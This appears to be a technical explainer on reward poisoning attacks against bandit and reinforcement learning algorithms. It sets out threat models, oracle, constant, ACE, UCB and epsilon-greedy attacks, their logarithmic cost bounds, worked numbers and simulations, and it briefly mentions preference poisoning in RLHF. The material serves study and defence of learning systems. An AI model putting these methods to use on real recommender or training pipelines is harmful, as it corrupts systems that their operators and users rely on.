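# Reward poisoning attacks on stochastic bandits and reinforcement learning agents

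## Bandits, Markov decision processes and the attacker between learner and world

Reward poisoning is an attack on a system that learns by trial and error. The environment produces a reward for the system's latest action, and the attacker changes that reward before the system receives it. A learner (the algorithm under attack) that trusts the altered rewards can end up preferring the actions the attacker wants. Recommender systems, ad placement and adaptive medical trials all use algorithms of this kind. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) showed that the total change an attacker needs to make to the rewards may grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This result and later ones use the vocabulary of two standard models, the stochastic bandit and the Markov decision process.

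### The stochastic bandit

A news site picks one of several articles to show each visitor, who either clicks on it or does not. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses this example to introduce the stochastic multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. There are K arms (the articles) and T rounds (the visitors). In round t the learner pulls an arm aₜ and receives a reward rₜ, here 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. It finds out nothing in that round about the articles it did not show. The rewards of arm i are drawn independently from a fixed distribution whose mean, μᵢ, is unknown to the learner. In this example, μᵢ is the article's click-through rate. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) applied a richer version of the model to Yahoo's front page.

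Regret measures how well the learner does. It is the shortfall against always pulling the best arm:

R(T) = T·μ* − Σₜ μ(aₜ),

where μ* is the highest of the K means and μ(aₜ) is the mean of the arm pulled in round t. Suppose 10% of visitors click on one article and 6% on another. Each showing of the weaker article adds 0.04 to the regret, so a thousand showings cost 40 clicks in expectation. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than T, written o(T). Such a learner can pull inferior arms in only a vanishing share of rounds, and the better algorithms keep regret down to the order of log T.

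In textbooks, an arm's "gap" is the best arm's mean minus that arm's mean. Papers on attacks usually measure how far each other arm's mean lies above the mean of the attacker's target arm, which is normally not the best arm. From here on, "gap" has this second meaning.

The learner has to explore to keep regret low, because an arm may look poor in its first few pulls only by chance. The three algorithms that attackers have studied most explore in different ways.

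- Epsilon-greedy picks an arm uniformly at random with probability εₜ, and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. A constant εₜ would waste a fixed share of rounds for ever, so analyses usually let it shrink, often like 1/t.
- UCB (upper confidence bound) picks the arm with the largest value of μ̂ᵢ + 3σ√(log t / Nᵢ). Here μ̂ᵢ is the arm's average observed reward, Nᵢ the number of times the learner has pulled it, and σ a bound on the noise. This is the version that Jun and colleagues attack; the second term is a bonus for arms about which the learner knows little.
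- Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean, draws one value from each distribution, and picks the arm with the highest draw.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) has an example that shows the contrast. Arms 1 and 2 have each been pulled a thousand times, with 600 and 400 successes. Arm 3 has been pulled five times, with two successes. Epsilon-greedy picks arm 1 in most rounds and splits its random pulls evenly among the three arms, although arm 2 has almost no chance of being the best. Thompson sampling picks arms 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. With σ = 1/2, which is enough for any reward between 0 and 1, the UCB indices are roughly 0.73, 0.53 and 2.25, so UCB pulls arm 3 next.

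All of these rules rely on the recorded rewards for information about the environment, so an attacker who can edit those rewards can change the averages and influence nearly every choice the learner makes. The only exceptions are epsilon-greedy's random pulls, which ignore the rewards.

### Markov decision processes

In a bandit, showing one article has no effect on who arrives next. Reinforcement learning drops this assumption, and its usual model, the Markov decision process (MDP), adds a state. In state s the learner takes an action a, receives a reward R(s, a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). For a warehouse, the state might be the stock on the shelves and the action an order to the supplier, and the transitions would depend on customer demand. A policy assigns an action to every state. A bandit is an MDP with a single state, and its arms are the actions.

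Because an action now affects later rewards as well as the next one, the learner cannot rank actions by their immediate mean reward. It ranks them by the value function Q(s, a), the expected total reward from taking a in s and following a given policy afterwards. A discount factor γ below 1 keeps the total finite by weighting a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ; with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. The values of the best policy, written Q*, satisfy Bellman's equation,

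Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ],

and the best policy takes the action with the highest Q* in every state. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, also treat the average-reward criterion, under which the learner maximises its long-run mean reward per step without discounting. That suits work with no natural end, such as keeping the warehouse stocked. Regret carries over directly: it is T times the best achievable average reward, minus what the learner collected.

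Q-learning, the most common target of attacks in small MDPs, stores an estimate of Q* for every state and action. After each step it moves the entry for (s, a) part of the way towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward it has just received. Because each entry depends on the entries for later states, one false reward can spread backwards into the estimates for all the states that lead to it. An attacker can exploit this spread, which does not occur in bandits, but it also makes the effect of a given change harder to predict.

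### The attack, step by step

Jun and colleagues put the attacker between the bandit and the learner. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses the same arrangement for Q-learning.

1. The learner pulls an arm or, in an MDP, takes an action in its current state.
2. The environment produces the true reward rₜ and, in an MDP, the next state.
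3. The attacker observes the choice, the reward and any transition, and picks a change δₜ, which may be zero.
4. The learner receives rₜ + δₜ, without knowing that anyone has touched it, and updates its estimates.

Say the site shows article 3 and the visitor clicks. The true reward is 1. The attacker subtracts 0.6, the learner records 0.4, and article 3 looks a little worse than it is. (A real site might notice that 0.4 is not a possible number of clicks. The first attacks assumed that any real number would pass, and relaxing that assumption changes the results.)

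The attacker moves after the learner has committed to an arm. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Shroff (2019) contrast this with a corruption model in which the attacker must choose a change for every arm before the learner picks one. In that model, a randomised learner can prevent the attacker from predicting its choice, and robust algorithms exist. Liu and Shroff attribute the opposite conclusions of the two lines of work to this difference in timing.

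Jun and colleagues describe one way an attacker could get into this position. Large companies build such systems from separate components that select the arm, collect the reward and update the policy, and an attacker could tamper with the data as it passes between them. Zhang and colleagues describe a less technical route. Many systems take their rewards from user feedback, so a hostile user who answers a chatbot's friendly greeting with anger gives it a false reward. The second route needs no break-in, but it gives the attacker much less control over the size of the change to the reward.

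### The choices that define a threat model

Results on reward poisoning are hard to compare without knowing the attacker's goal, what it can change and when, what it knows, and how attack cost is measured.

In most of the literature, the attacker wants the learner to adopt a target arm or a target policy. An attack on a bandit succeeds if the learner pulls the target arm in T − o(T) rounds, which is all but a vanishing share of them. Most papers also require the attack cost to be o(T). Zhang and colleagues allow a partial target policy, which constrains the learner only in the states the attacker cares about. Their running example is a row of five states with a prize at one end, where the attacker wants a learner at the other end to keep walking into the wall. Other attackers have no particular target. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the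 attacker wants the best policy found during training to perform as badly as possible. A learner stuck on an inferior target arm suffers regret proportional to T, but a learner can also suffer that much regret without settling on the target arm.

Strictly, reward poisoning changes only the reward signal. Environment poisoning is broader and includes changes to the reward function or the transition probabilities of the environment in which the learner trains or plans. Rakhsha and colleagues study both kinds of change together, and the attacker in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024) can change the next state as well as the reward. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), a paper on corrupting the human preference data used to tune language models, gives an overview of the field that also includes attackers who replace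 the learner's action before it takes effect.

The protocol above describes an online attack, in which the attacker must choose each change before seeing later rounds. Liu and Shroff also consider a site that serves visitors all day and updates its algorithm at night. The attacker can then look at the whole day's log and edit it all at once before the update, which makes the attack easier. The attacker's goal also changes to making the learner pull the target arm in the next round with high probability. In a related case, studied by Rakhsha and colleagues, a planning agent receives a complete but already poisoned description of an MDP and computes the best policy for it without exploring.

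A white-box attacker knows both the environment and the learner's algorithm, while a black-box attacker lacks knowledge of one or both. Researchers use these terms loosely, and a lot of work falls between the two. Jun and colleagues' attacker knows which algorithm the learner runs but not the mean rewards, while Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker knows the MDP but not the algorithm. The attacker in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) initially knows neither the MDP nor the algorithm.

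The definition of attack cost is the choice most likely to mislead a reader who moves between papers. The default measure is the total change, the sum of |δₜ| over all rounds. Other measures are the number of rounds in which δₜ is not zero and the largest single |δₜ|. Suppose one attacker subtracts 0.5 in each of a hundred rounds and another subtracts 50 once. Both make a total change of 50, and if both target the same arm, they lower its final average by the same amount. But the first attacker changes a hundred rounds and the second changes only one, by a hundred times as much. Which attack is stealthier depends on the defender. A filter for implausible values catches the second, whereas an audit of randomly chosen rounds is far more likely to catch the first.

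Attacks on planning agents have no rounds to add up, so their cost is some measure of distance between the original and the poisoned environment. Zhang and colleagues depart furthest from the default. They cap the size of any single change and use "attack cost" for the number of rounds in which the learner's estimates do not yet favour the target policy, which is a measure of delay.

| Set-up | What the attacker changes | Knows the environment? | Knows the algorithm? | Cost |
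|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues | rewards, online | only the noise level | yes | total change |
| Liu and Shroff, online | rewards, online | only the noise level | no | total change |
| Liu and Shroff, stored data | logged rewards | sees the full log | yes | root of the summed squared changes |
| Rakhsha and colleagues | rewards and transitions | yes | no | distance between environments, or average change per step |
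| Zhang and colleagues | rewards, online | yes | yes | rounds off target, under a cap on each change |

### Three neighbouring problems

Reward poisoning differs from the adversarial bandit problem, in which the rewards the learner observes are real. *The best of both worlds* (Bubeck and Slivkins, 2012) describes stochastic and adversarial rewards as the two main settings of bandit research. In the adversarial setting, no fixed distributions are assumed and an opponent may choose the rewards arbitrarily, but the learner still aims to maximize those rewards, and its regret is calculated from them. Under reward poisoning, the visitor still clicks and the site still earns its money, but the attacker falsifies the record. The learner's goal is to maximize the true rewards, which it never observes.

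Algorithms built for adversarial rewards offer limited protection against reward poisoning. Exp3, the standard example, guarantees regret of order √T however the rewards are generated. Suppose an attacker wants the learner to pull a target arm, and lowers the rewards of every other arm by a fixed amount large enough to make the target look best. The guarantee still holds, but it now applies to the poisoned rewards, and low regret on those requires pulling the target arm in almost every round.

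Reward shaping also alters the reward before it reaches the learner, but its purpose is to help. Designers add bonuses that speed up learning, usually through potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. This method assigns each state a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over many steps the intermediate potentials cancel, so the value of every action in s shifts by the same amount, −Φ(s), and the actions keep their ranking. A poisoner needs to change that ranking, but the mathematics is otherwise similar enough that Zhang and colleagues also offer their framework to well-meaning teachers.

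Test-time attacks target a policy that has finished learning. The attacker distorts the policy's observations, for instance by altering a few pixels in a video game frame, to make it take a bad action. The policy does not change, so it acts normally again once its observations are clean. A poisoned learner, by contrast, has corrupted estimates and will act on them even in rounds where the attacker does nothing.

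## Why lowering the rewards of the other arms costs so little

An attacker who lowers the rewards of every arm except the target has to act only when the learner pulls one of those other arms. Once the lowered rewards make these arms look worse than the target, the learner seldom pulls them again. This is why the attack cost that Jun and colleagues found is logarithmic. Their proof is short, and each step relies on an assumption about the attacker or the learner.

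### The oracle attack

Suppose to begin with that the attacker knows the mean of every arm. It chooses a small margin ε > 0. When the learner pulls the target, the attacker leaves the reward alone. When the learner pulls another arm i, the attacker subtracts

cᵢ = max{μᵢ − μ_target + ε, 0}.

Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack. It makes any arm that is better than the target appear to have a mean exactly ε below the target's, and it doesn't change arms whose means are already at least ε below.

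The attacker subtracts the same amount from arm i every time, so the altered rewards are still independent draws from a fixed distribution, with the same noise as before. The learner therefore faces an ordinary stochastic bandit problem in which the target is the best arm, and, as in the earlier example of Exp3, its regret guarantee limits how often it pulls the other arms. Suppose the guarantee is a regret of at most C log T, where C depends on the means but not on T. Each pull of another arm adds at least ε to the regret in the altered problem, so the learner makes at most (C/ε) log T such pulls in expectation and pulls the target in the remaining T − O(log T) rounds. Each pull of arm i adds cᵢ to the attack cost, so the expected cost is at most the largest cᵢ times (C/ε) log T.

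The same division works for any no-regret learner. If the learner's regret in the altered problem is R(T), the attack cost is at most R(T) times the largest cᵢ/ε, so regret of order √T limits the attack cost to order √T. A stronger regret guarantee therefore lowers the upper bound on the attack cost. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion for bandits without fixed reward distributions. Its attack makes any no-regret learner for adversarial bandits pull the target arm in T − o(T) rounds with an attack cost of o(T).

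The logarithm comes from exploration, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) explain in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*. UCB stops pulling an inferior arm once the arm's bonus is less than half its shortfall, unless one of the averages is unusually far from its mean. With the bonus that Jun and colleagues use, the probability of such a deviation in round t is at most 2/t^3.5, so deviations add at most a small constant to the expected number of pulls, however long the learner runs. The learner needs the other pulls to shrink the bonus. Since the bonus is proportional to √(log t / N), where N is the number of times the arm has been pulled, the number of these pulls is proportional to log T.

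No algorithm that works on every bandit problem can explore much less. If the number of times a learner pulls inferior arms always grows more slowly than any power of T, it must pull each inferior arm at least about log T / KL times, where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the arm's rewards differ from the best arm's. Lai and Robbins proved this in 1985, as *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) recounts. A learner that gave up on arms sooner would sometimes abandon the best one after an unlucky start. The attacker has to lower the rewards from these unavoidable pulls.

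### A worked example

Suppose a bandit has three arms with means 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and normally distributed noise with σ = 0.1. The target is arm 3, the worst arm. To make the other arms look worse than the target by a margin of 0.1, the attacker subtracts 0.5 from every reward of arm 1 and 0.2 from every reward of arm 2. Both arms then appear to have a mean of 0.4.

The learner runs UCB with a bonus of 0.3√(log t / N), using natural logarithms. It keeps returning to another arm as long as 0.4 + 0.3√(log t / N) exceeds the target's index, which is close to 0.5. The two are equal at N = 9 log t. Over a million rounds, this gives about 124 pulls of each non-target arm and an attack cost of 124 × (0.5 + 0.2), or about 87. Over ten million rounds, it gives 145 pulls of each and a cost of about 102.

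Meanwhile, the learner earns 0.5 in nearly every round in which it could have earned 0.9, so it loses about 400,000 in reward over a million rounds and 4 million over ten million. Running ten times as long multiplies the lost reward by ten and the attack cost by less than 1.2.

This calculation ignores the target's own bonus and the random error in the averages. After a million rounds the target's bonus is about 0.001, and including it removes two or three pulls of each arm. The choice of UCB matters more. For normal rewards with this margin and noise, the Lai and Robbins lower bound is about 2 log T pulls of each arm, while UCB makes 9 log T. Even if the learner explored as little as this bound permits, the attack cost would still be about 19 over a million rounds.

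The attacker chooses the margin, and against UCB it is the small margins that are expensive. The number of pulls falls with the square of the margin, while the change per pull grows only in proportion to it. For the same three arms over a million rounds:

| Margin | Apparent mean of the other arms | Pulls of each | Average change to arm 1 per pull | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 497 | 0.45 | 298 |
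| 0.1 | 0.4 | 124 | 0.5 | 87 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 31 | 0.6 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 5 | 0.9 | 7.5 |

Jun and colleagues show that an attacker who knows T in advance should let the margin grow like √(log T), which makes the attack cost grow like √(log T) too. The larger margin lowers the total because the attacker makes fewer, though larger, changes. In *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, Zuo (2020) gives an attack on UCB that achieves nearly the same rate without needing to know T.

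### Raising the target instead

The attacker could instead add 0.5 to every reward from the target arm, raising its apparent mean to 1.0. The target would again appear best by a margin of 0.1, and the learner would again pull it almost all the time. But the attacker would have to change the reward in each of those rounds. Over a million rounds, the attack cost would be about 500,000, more than 5,000 times the cost of lowering the other arms. Jun and colleagues point out that success conflicts with low cost here, because a successful attack means T − o(T) pulls of the target, which makes the cost linear in T.

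An attacker who raises the target arm's rewards can't reduce the total change needed by acting early and then stopping. An arm's average moves only when the learner pulls the arm. Once the attacker has lowered arm 1's average, it stays low because the learner avoids that arm. But the learner pulls the target in almost every round, and each unaltered reward moves the target's average back towards 0.5. To hold that average at 0.9 after N pulls, the attacker must have added 0.4N in total, whatever the timing.

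Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, made this precise for UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling. They model arms as sellers who alter their own rewards within a budget, as a restaurant does when it offers discounts in the hope of better ratings. For UCB, they prove that the expected number of pulls of an inferior arm is at most

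max{3B/Δ, 81σ² log T/Δ²} + 3,

where B is the arm's budget and Δ is the best arm's lead over it in true mean. In the example the target trails by 0.4, so it needs a budget of at least 133,000 or so to get nearly all of a million pulls. The bound also holds if the other inferior arms alter their rewards, in either direction, so long as nobody lowers the rewards of the best arm. Lowering arm 2 alone would therefore achieve very little. The attack is cheap only because the attacker can reach the best arm.

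This may explain why real manipulation so often takes the expensive form. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, cite research on Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in return for five-star reviews. A seller can buy praise for its own product, but it has no access to the ratings that other people's customers leave. (It could post fake bad reviews of competitors, though it would need some for each of them.)

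Zeng and colleagues also found a setting in which an attacker with access to every arm must still raise the target arm's apparent mean. The attacker can only add fake records to the learner's data before learning starts, and each record must contain a valid reward. If the target's true mean is at the bottom of the valid range, the attacker cannot make any other arm look worse than the target, so it has to raise the target slightly. Raising it by ρ takes a number of records proportional to ρT, while keeping the other arms' bonuses below ρ takes a number proportional to K log T / ρ². The total is smallest when ρ shrinks as T grows, and is then about T^(2/3)·(K log T)^(1/3) records, two thirds of them for the target. This total is sublinear in T but far larger than log T. When the target's mean is a fixed distance above the bottom of the range, the attack needs only about K log T records, almost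 all of them for the other arms.

### What happens when the attacker does not know the gaps

The oracle attack requires the true means, which an attacker will rarely have. The obvious substitute is a constant attack, which subtracts the same amount A from every reward that does not come from the target. Jun and colleagues prove that it succeeds if and only if A exceeds the largest gap. In the example, the gaps are 0.4 and 0.1. With A = 0.5, the other arms appear to have means of 0.4 and 0.1, so the learner favors the target. With A = 0.3, arm 1 still appears to have a mean of 0.6, so the learner pulls it almost all the time. The attack fails even though the attacker subtracts 0.3 in nearly every round, or about 300,000 over a million rounds. When A is slightly too low, the total amount subtracted therefore grows linearly with the number of rounds instead of logarithmically.

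Jun and colleagues simulated ten thousand rounds each of epsilon-greedy and UCB with two arms, a gap of 1, and constants of 1.2 and 0.8. With the larger constant, both learners pulled the target in almost every round, and the total change to the rewards grew logarithmically with the number of rounds.

Setting A very high would be safe, but Jun and colleagues object that it wastes effort on arms with small gaps. That depends on the learner. Epsilon-greedy explores every arm at the same rate however bad it looks, so any excess is wasted. In the example, the constant attack with A = 0.5 lowers rewards by a total of 1.0 for each pair of exploratory pulls, while the oracle attack lowers them by 0.7. UCB pulls an arm less often the worse it looks. Arm 2, now 0.4 below the target, gets only about 8 pulls in a million rounds, and the total reduction is 66, compared with 87 for the oracle attack with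 the same margin. The more serious weakness is that the attacker cannot know whether A is large enough.

Liu and Shroff removed the guesswork with an attack they call Adaptive attack by Constant Estimation, or ACE. The attacker sees each reward before altering it, so it can keep its own honest averages, μ̂, of the unaltered rewards. It also needs to know how far these averages might be from the true means. For an arm with n pulls, the allowance is

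β(n) = √( (2σ²/n) · log(π²Kn²/3δ) ).

With probability of at least 1 − δ, every average stays within β(n) of its true mean in every round. The n² inside the logarithm makes the allowance wide enough to cover all rounds at once. In the worst case the attacker has underestimated arm a and overestimated the target, so arm a's gap is less than

μ̂_a − μ̂_target + β(N_a) + β(N_target).

ACE subtracts this amount from the reward whenever the learner pulls arm a, or nothing if the amount is negative. The attacker has to know σ, but not the arms' mean rewards or the learner's algorithm.

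The excess over the true gap is at most 2β(N_a) + 2β(N_target), which can never be more than 4β(1). Liu and Shroff conclude that, against any learner whose regret is O(log T) with high probability, the total cost is

O( Σₐ (gapₐ + 4β(1)) · log T ),

where the sum runs over the other arms and an arm below the target counts as having a gap of zero. This is the cost of the oracle attack plus a term for noise. The noise term is not small at first. With three arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, β(1) is about 0.33, so the first change to arm 1 could be around 1.05 where 0.4 would only just have closed the gap. After a hundred pulls, the allowance is down to about 0.05.

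The proof has a weakness, however. It reuses the logarithmic number of pulls from the constant attack, in which each other arm has a fixed apparent mean below the target's. Under ACE, the distance between these means consists of the two allowances, which shrink as data accumulate, so the other arms' apparent means rise towards the target's. A regret guarantee for fixed distributions doesn't directly cover rewards that drift like this, and a learner may well pull the other arms more often as the distance shrinks. The attacker could keep the means apart by making every change larger by a small constant, although some drift would remain.

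In Liu and Shroff's simulations, ACE worked against all three standard algorithms: epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling. They used two arms with noise of 0.1, ran 100 trials of 100,000 rounds each, and varied the gap. The share of rounds in which the learners pulled the target did not shrink over time, and the attack cost stayed within a logarithmic bound and rose with the gap. The attack cost was highest for UCB, because it keeps exploring after the other two have largely settled. Liu and Shroff also ran the attacks that Jun and colleagues had designed specifically for epsilon-greedy and UCB. ACE's attack cost was slightly higher than that of the epsilon-greedy attack and much higher than that of the UCB attack, so not knowing the algorithm raises the attack cost. These are small synthetic problems with well-behaved noise, and they test the mathematics rather than any deployed system.

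### The premises

The low cost depends on five conditions, and much of the later research asks what happens when one of them fails.

- The attacker sees which arm the learner has pulled before it chooses a change. That is why rounds on the target are free. In the corruption model with the opposite order of moves, as Jun and colleagues note, each round costs as much as the largest change prepared for any arm, so the oracle attack in the example would cost 0.5 in every round.
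- Changes can be of any size. An attacker who has to report valid rewards can erase clicks, but it cannot make an article look worse than one that nobody ever clicks on.
- The attacker can alter each arm without affecting the others. If the learner predicts click-through rates from features that several articles share, lowering the rewards of one article may also lower its estimate for the target.
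- The learner explores little. Suppose epsilon-greedy explores in a constant 10% of rounds. With three arms, it pulls each of the other two in at least one round out of thirty for ever, and the oracle attack costs about 23,000 over a million rounds. The cost is then linear in T, and the learner never gives the target all but a vanishing share of its pulls.
- Every reward counts in full. The learner gives a false reward the same weight as a true one, never discards an outlier, and never checks a reward against a second source.

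## How the learner's algorithm sets the price of the attack

The attack cost is roughly the gap times the number of times the learner tries arms other than the target. The attacker can't change the gap, but it can get some learners to try those arms less often. Epsilon-greedy explores on a schedule that doesn't depend on rewards, so the attacker has to alter the reward on every exploratory pull. UCB explores an arm less when the arm looks worse, so an attacker who exploits this may have to alter the rewards on only one or two pulls. Jun and colleagues designed a separate attack for each algorithm, and neither requires knowing the true means.

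### Epsilon-greedy

Exploratory pulls are beyond the attacker's control. The most it can achieve is to make the learner pull the target in every other round, and for this the target needs the highest recorded average. Whenever the learner pulls some other arm i, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to ensure that

μ̂ᵢ ≤ μ̂_target − 2β(N_target).

Here μ̂ᵢ is the average the learner has recorded, false rewards included, and N_target is the number of times it has pulled the target. β is the allowance for sampling error that also appears in ACE, and it shrinks roughly like 1/√N. If Sᵢ is the sum of the rewards already recorded for arm i, and Nᵢ counts its pulls including the current one, the attacker subtracts

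max{Sᵢ + rₜ − Nᵢ·(μ̂_target − 2β(N_target)), 0}.

Take the earlier example of three arms with means 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, where the target is arm 3 and σ = 0.1. Suppose the target has averaged 0.5 over a thousand pulls, so 2β is about 0.04 and the attacker must keep arm 1's average at or below 0.46. Arm 1 has a recorded average of 0.46 after nine pulls, and its tenth pull gives a reward of 0.9. The attacker subtracts 0.44, which is the 0.4 gap between the means of arms 1 and 3 plus the 0.04 margin.

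The proof that the target always has the highest recorded average is by induction. Assume that it does after some round. If the learner next explores another arm, the attacker restores the required distance. If the learner pulls the target, only the target's average changes, and a few poor rewards could lower it below another arm's. But when the attacker last lowered arm i, the target's average was at most β above its true mean, and with high probability it will never be more than β below that mean. Any fall is therefore less than 2β, which is why the attacker leaves a distance of 2β.

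The total that the attacker subtracts from arm i is less than

Nᵢ·(gapᵢ + β(Nᵢ) + 3β(N_target)).

If epsilon-greedy explores with probability cK/t, it explores each arm about c log T times over T rounds. The attack cost is then of order (sum of gaps)·log T + σK√(log T), ignoring log log factors. The noise term, σK√(log T), grows more slowly than the gap term, so for large T the cost is close to each arm's gap times its number of exploratory pulls, summed over the arms. The attacker does not have to maintain a permanent margin, because epsilon-greedy exploits whichever arm is ahead, however small its lead.

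Jun and colleagues tested this attack on two arms with a gap of 0.1, noise of 0.1 and an exploration probability of 1/t. In 10,000 rounds the learner pulled the target 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it. The six pulls of the other arm under attack are about what the initial pull and random exploration would produce.

### UCB with a fixed margin

Being ahead on averages isn't enough against UCB, because of its bonus of 3σ√(log t / N). Jun and colleagues therefore push each other arm further down, by an extra margin Δ₀:

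μ̂ᵢ ≤ μ̂_target − 2β(N_target) − Δ₀.

The learner can return to arm i only when the arm's bonus exceeds Δ₀. This limits the arm to 2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²)·log T pulls, so with high probability the target gets at least

T − (K − 1)·(2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²)·log T)

pulls. The attacker subtracts at most Nᵢ·(gapᵢ + Δ₀ + 4β(Nᵢ)) from arm i in total. With Δ₀ of the same order as σ, the attack cost grows like log T.

In the simulation, UCB pulled the target in all but 2 of ten million rounds under attack, compared with only 156 rounds without the attack. The bound allows far more pulls of the other arm, about 147 when Δ₀ = σ, for example. Jun and colleagues explain that the first changes lower the other arm's average reward so much that the target looks best for a long time. These changes are large because β is large while the target has few pulls.

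How large should the margin be? To keep UCB away from an arm until round T after only N pulls, the attacker has to hold the arm's average about 3σ√(log T / N) below the target's. Ignoring noise in the averages, the total it subtracts from that arm is

N·gap + 3σ√(N log T).

Both terms increase with N, so the attack that changes rewards the least allows only one pull. An attacker who knows T can do this by making one large change to the reward from each of the other arms when the learner first pulls that arm. The total change per arm is then the gap plus 3σ√(log T), and the part that depends on the gap doesn't grow with T. Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who doesn't know T could do as well.

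### A margin that grows with each pull

Zuo's attack uses a margin of 3σ·θⁿ, where n is the number of times the learner has pulled the arm and θ is a growth factor of 1.1. The margin is modest after the first pull, but it grows with every pull, so the attacker pushes the arm's average down further each time the learner returns to it.

The learner returns to an arm with n pulls only if 3σ√(log t / n) exceeds 3σ·θⁿ, so θⁿ must be smaller than √(log t). Because θⁿ grows exponentially in n and √(log t) grows very slowly in t, each arm gets at most log_θ √(log T) pulls, rounded up, which is of order log log T. The bound is 15 pulls per arm for ten million rounds and 29 for 10¹⁰⁰ rounds. The margin never has to be much larger than 3σ√(log T), so the attack cost is of order Kσ√(log T) plus the sum of the gaps, again ignoring log log factors.

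The bound of 15 is loose because it leaves out the n under the square root. With that n included, UCB stops after six pulls in ten million rounds. The same kind of calculation gives these approximate figures for the three-arm example, with no allowance for noise in the averages:

| Learner | Attack | Pulls of each other arm in 1 million / 10 million rounds | Attack cost in 1 million / 10 million rounds |
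|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, exploring with probability 3/t | keep the target just ahead | 14 / 16 | 7 / 8 |
| UCB | fixed margin of 0.1 | 124 / 145 | 87 / 102 |
| UCB | margin growing by 10% with each pull | 6 / 6 | 9.4 / 9.4 |
| UCB | one large change per arm, T known | 1 / 1 | 2.7 / 2.9 |

Asymptotically, the growing margin means that attacking UCB requires less total reward corruption than attacking epsilon-greedy. At these horizons it requires slightly more, because √(log T) and log T are both small and constant factors dominate. If the epsilon-greedy learner explored twice as often, attacking it would require twice as much corruption, more than attacking UCB.

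The low totals also depend on changes that are easy to notice. In the one-change attack over a million rounds, the attacker lowers one of arm 1's rewards from about 0.9 to about −0.6, which is fifteen standard deviations below the arm's mean.

### What no attack can avoid

Zuo also proved the first lower bounds on the attack cost. The paper's later version, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2024), gives them explicit constants and adds a bound for Thompson sampling. All the bounds are for two arms with normally distributed rewards, where the target is the worse arm and T is sufficiently large.

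For UCB, an attacker who spends less than

gap + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1

fails: with probability 0.9 the learner pulls the better arm in more than T/26 rounds. To see why, suppose the better arm has had no more than T/26 pulls, and look at the last round in which the learner chose the target. By then the target has at least 25 times as many pulls as the better arm, and its bonus is at most a fifth as large. The target can have the higher index only if the better arm's average has fallen below the target's by most of the better arm's own bonus. With N pulls, this takes a total change of at least N·gap plus a multiple of σ√(N log T), and the smallest possible value is at N = 1. The argument is the earlier cost calculation run in reverse.

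The bound establishes how the attack cost grows with T but gives a poor estimate of its size. With σ = 2, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the bound is about 0.7, while the cost of Zuo's attack in simulation was 30.3. With σ = 0.1 and the same gap, the bound is negative.

For epsilon-greedy with exploration probability 2c/t, an attacker who changes rewards by less than c·gap·(log T)/6 in total fails with probability 0.8, meaning the learner pulls the better arm in more than T/4 rounds. The learner explores that arm at least 0.5c log T times whatever rewards it receives, and the attacker has to cancel the gap in all of those pulls. Jun and colleagues' attack also changes rewards by a total of order log T, so no attack can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

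The early version of Zuo's paper suggested that UCB is perhaps the easiest algorithm to exploit, in contrast to randomised ones such as epsilon-greedy. But Thompson sampling is also randomised, and Zuo's attack on it has an attack cost of order √(log T), like the attack on UCB. This counts against randomness as the explanation. Thompson sampling and UCB are alike in exploring an arm less when its average reward is low.

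Zuo studies a version of Thompson sampling that draws a value for each arm from a normal distribution centred on the arm's average, with variance 1/N. The attacker again uses a margin that grows exponentially with the number of pulls, now by a factor of e each time, plus a constant to allow for the randomness of the draws. The matching lower bound is gap + 0.1√(log T). If the attacker stays below this bound, the better arm keeps a small chance of producing the highest draw in each round, which adds up to at least T^0.8 pulls over many rounds. The unaltered rewards from those pulls dilute the false ones until the learner picks the better arm in a constant share of rounds.

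The later version also uses e as the growth factor against UCB, which lowers the bound on pulls to 0.5·log log T, rounded up. That is two pulls for a million rounds, and in the simulations neither UCB nor Thompson sampling pulled the other arm more than twice. The attack costs for two arms over a million rounds were:

| Noise σ | Gap | UCB, attack by Jun and colleagues | UCB, attack by Zuo | Thompson sampling, attack by Zuo |
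|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 1.3 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 247.3 | 3.6 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 239.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 475.5 | 31.0 | 26.7 |

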